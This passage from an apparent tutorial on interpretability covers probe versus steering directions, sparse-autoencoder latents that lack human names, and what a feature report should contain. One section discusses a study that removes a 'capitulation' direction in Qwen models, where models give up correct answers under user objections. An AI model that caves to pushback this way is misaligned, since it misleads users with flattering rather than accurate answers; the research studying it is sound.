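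Three models can't establish that rule. Each score comes from a different model, and only one removal had a clear effect. The direction with the middle score had the least favourable result, so the changes don't follow the order of the scores. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, and their intervals imply an uncertainty of about 5 points either way, so the smaller model may have a similar effect that the test was too imprecise to detect. Qwen 14B had a direction with an AUROC of 0.720 and would have been a useful fourth case, but a spending limit prevented the removal.

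The controls are also weaker than in the neutrino study. Aamir and Bin Adil used the failed direction in Qwen 1.5B as their negative control. Removing random directions from Qwen 7B would show more directly whether the drop was specific to the direction they tested.

The direction called "capitulation" might also partly track the kind of objection. A model saw each question once with each kind of objection, so whenever it gave in once and held firm once, the objections differed in kind. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed this and computed a separate direction within each kind. Every pair of these directions had a positive cosine, which suggests a shared component, but in Qwen 7B the cosines ranged from only 0.10 to 0.50. A fair description is "a direction that contributes to giving in, in Qwen 7B", which is close to the one they defend.

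### Why the best detector may be a poor lever

Even an accurate probe can be a bad direction to push along. Suppose an activation has two entries,

$$h_1 = T + n, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}n$$

where $T$ is 1 if the target is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is random variation with a standard deviation of 1 that has nothing to do with the target. The mean difference between the classes is $(1, 0)$. Reading $h_1$ alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, because $n$ gets in the way. A probe can cancel the noise by computing $h_1 - 2h_2$, which equals $T$ exactly, so its AUROC is 1.

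A step of length 1 along the probe's direction, $(1, -2)/\sqrt{5}$, moves the activation by only 0.45 in the direction in which the classes differ. The rest of the step changes $h_2$, which never changes with the target. If the model's behaviour depends on the mean difference, this step has less than half the effect of an equal step along the mean difference, and probably more side effects. But if later layers also computed $h_1 - 2h_2$, the probe's direction would work better, so choosing between the two directions requires an experiment.

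Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran one in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tried a series of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as the probe in the example does. A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so no direction could win just by pushing harder.

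For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference.

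The best probes for sentiment steered about as well as the mean difference, so a direction that detects a feature well doesn't always steer poorly. Directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

A small effect from steering along a probe is therefore weak evidence against the probe's name. The mismatch is less likely to explain Aamir and Bin Adil's null results, because they had removed mean differences. Successful steering doesn't confirm a name either, as the unknown-entity latent in Gemma showed.

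### Features without a human name

The procedure assumes that the feature matches some human category. A network learns whatever distinctions help it in training, and these need not match words that people use. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection by treating a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. On this view, the inputs that activate a latent form a concept, whether or not anyone has a word for it. If a latent seems to respond to several unrelated things, they are unrelated by the standards of human vocabulary.

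Their geometry can keep a familiar category from getting its own latent. In a standard SAE, a latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Suppose the activations for French lay between those for Spanish and those for Italian. Any flat boundary with French on its active side would then have some Spanish or Italian there too, so no single latent could fire on French alone. One latent could still fire on all three languages, and two latents could together identify French if one fired on French and Spanish and the other on French and Italian.

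Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch between a name and a latent as the share of inputs that fit the name or activate the latent, but not both. In the corpus of 10,000 texts, the French latent misses 136 Romance texts and fires on 184 non-Romance texts, so the mismatch is 3.2% for "Romance-language text", compared with 6.8% for "French". This measure is one minus accuracy and is just as misleading for rare categories, so it should be reported with a score such as F1, which Zhang and colleagues use in their own experiments.

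The objection is a good reason not to treat a name as a discovery about how the network divides up the world, but a weaker reason to avoid names, because a name with a stated range can be useful even if it isn't the network's own category. For the French latent, the researcher could write: "Fires on 75% to 92% of sentences in French, Spanish, Italian and Romanian, and on 2% to 4% of sentences in English, German and Polish." Someone sorting a collection in those seven languages can use this description even if the latent tracks a set of grammatical articles, and anyone with Portuguese text can see that the latent hasn't been tested on Portuguese.

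### What a report should contain

The table shows what the researcher would publish about the French latent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | The model, layer, SAE and latent number; a sentence counts as active if the latent is above zero on any token |
| Selection data | French and English encyclopedia sentences; the latent had the highest separation score in its layer, 0.90 |
| Categories tried | French without accents, Spanish, Italian, Romanian, German, Polish, English about France, ordinary text; three edits of Spanish sentences |
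| Label sources | The source of each category; for German, the language declared by Swiss sites, with a correction for the tenth of pages in French |
| Results | The firing rate, number of sentences and strength of activation in every category; precision in ordinary text |
| Baselines | The best score after shuffling the labels; the scores of the next-best latents |
| Name and range | Romance-language text, in single sentences from the languages tested |
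| Untested rivals | Articles shared by French, Spanish and Italian (needs Portuguese and Esperanto); behaviour on headlines, speech and code |

The model, layer and SAE belong in the report because a result may not hold for others. In PolarBERT, a latent in the second layer tracked depth in the detector with an AUROC of 0.99, but no latent in the last layer passed the tests for depth. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained four SAEs with different random starting points. A version of the bright-clean latent appeared in all four and passed every control in three.

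The report has to include the categories where the feature did badly and the candidate features that failed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a successful latent was the only one tested or the best of fifty. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues publish the scores of the latents they rejected. Aamir and Bin Adil list six departures from their plan and report that one of their main predictions was wrong.

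Label sources should include the exact definition of a positive case. In Qwen 1.5B, Aamir and Bin Adil found that simple doubt led to more wrong answers than an emotional objection did. When they also counted answers the model withdrew without replacing, the emotional objection appeared more damaging, although this difference was not statistically significant. Running the same model at lower numerical precision also changed about one label in ten.

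A score that combines precision and firing rate also needs the mix of text it assumes. Jørgensen and Hansen handle this by calculating F1 for a fixed share $\pi$ of positive texts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r_+}{2r_+ + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,r_- + (1-r_+)}$$

Here $r_+$ is the firing rate on texts that fit the name and $r_-$ is the rate on all others. For "Romance-language text", $r_+$ is 83% and $r_-$ is 2%, so F1 is 0.90 if half the texts are in Romance languages and 0.81 if 8% are. F1 would be 0.08 at 0.1%, the share that Jørgensen and Hansen chose for their data.

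Some rival explanations can't be tested with the available data, and the report should list those too. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues named one latent "auxiliary activity", after the partly recorded pulses it seemed to track. They tried to match events on the number of fully recorded pulses, but that number almost determined an event's class, so they found no usable pairs. The latent passed every control they could run, but it may still be tracking the number of fully recorded pulses.
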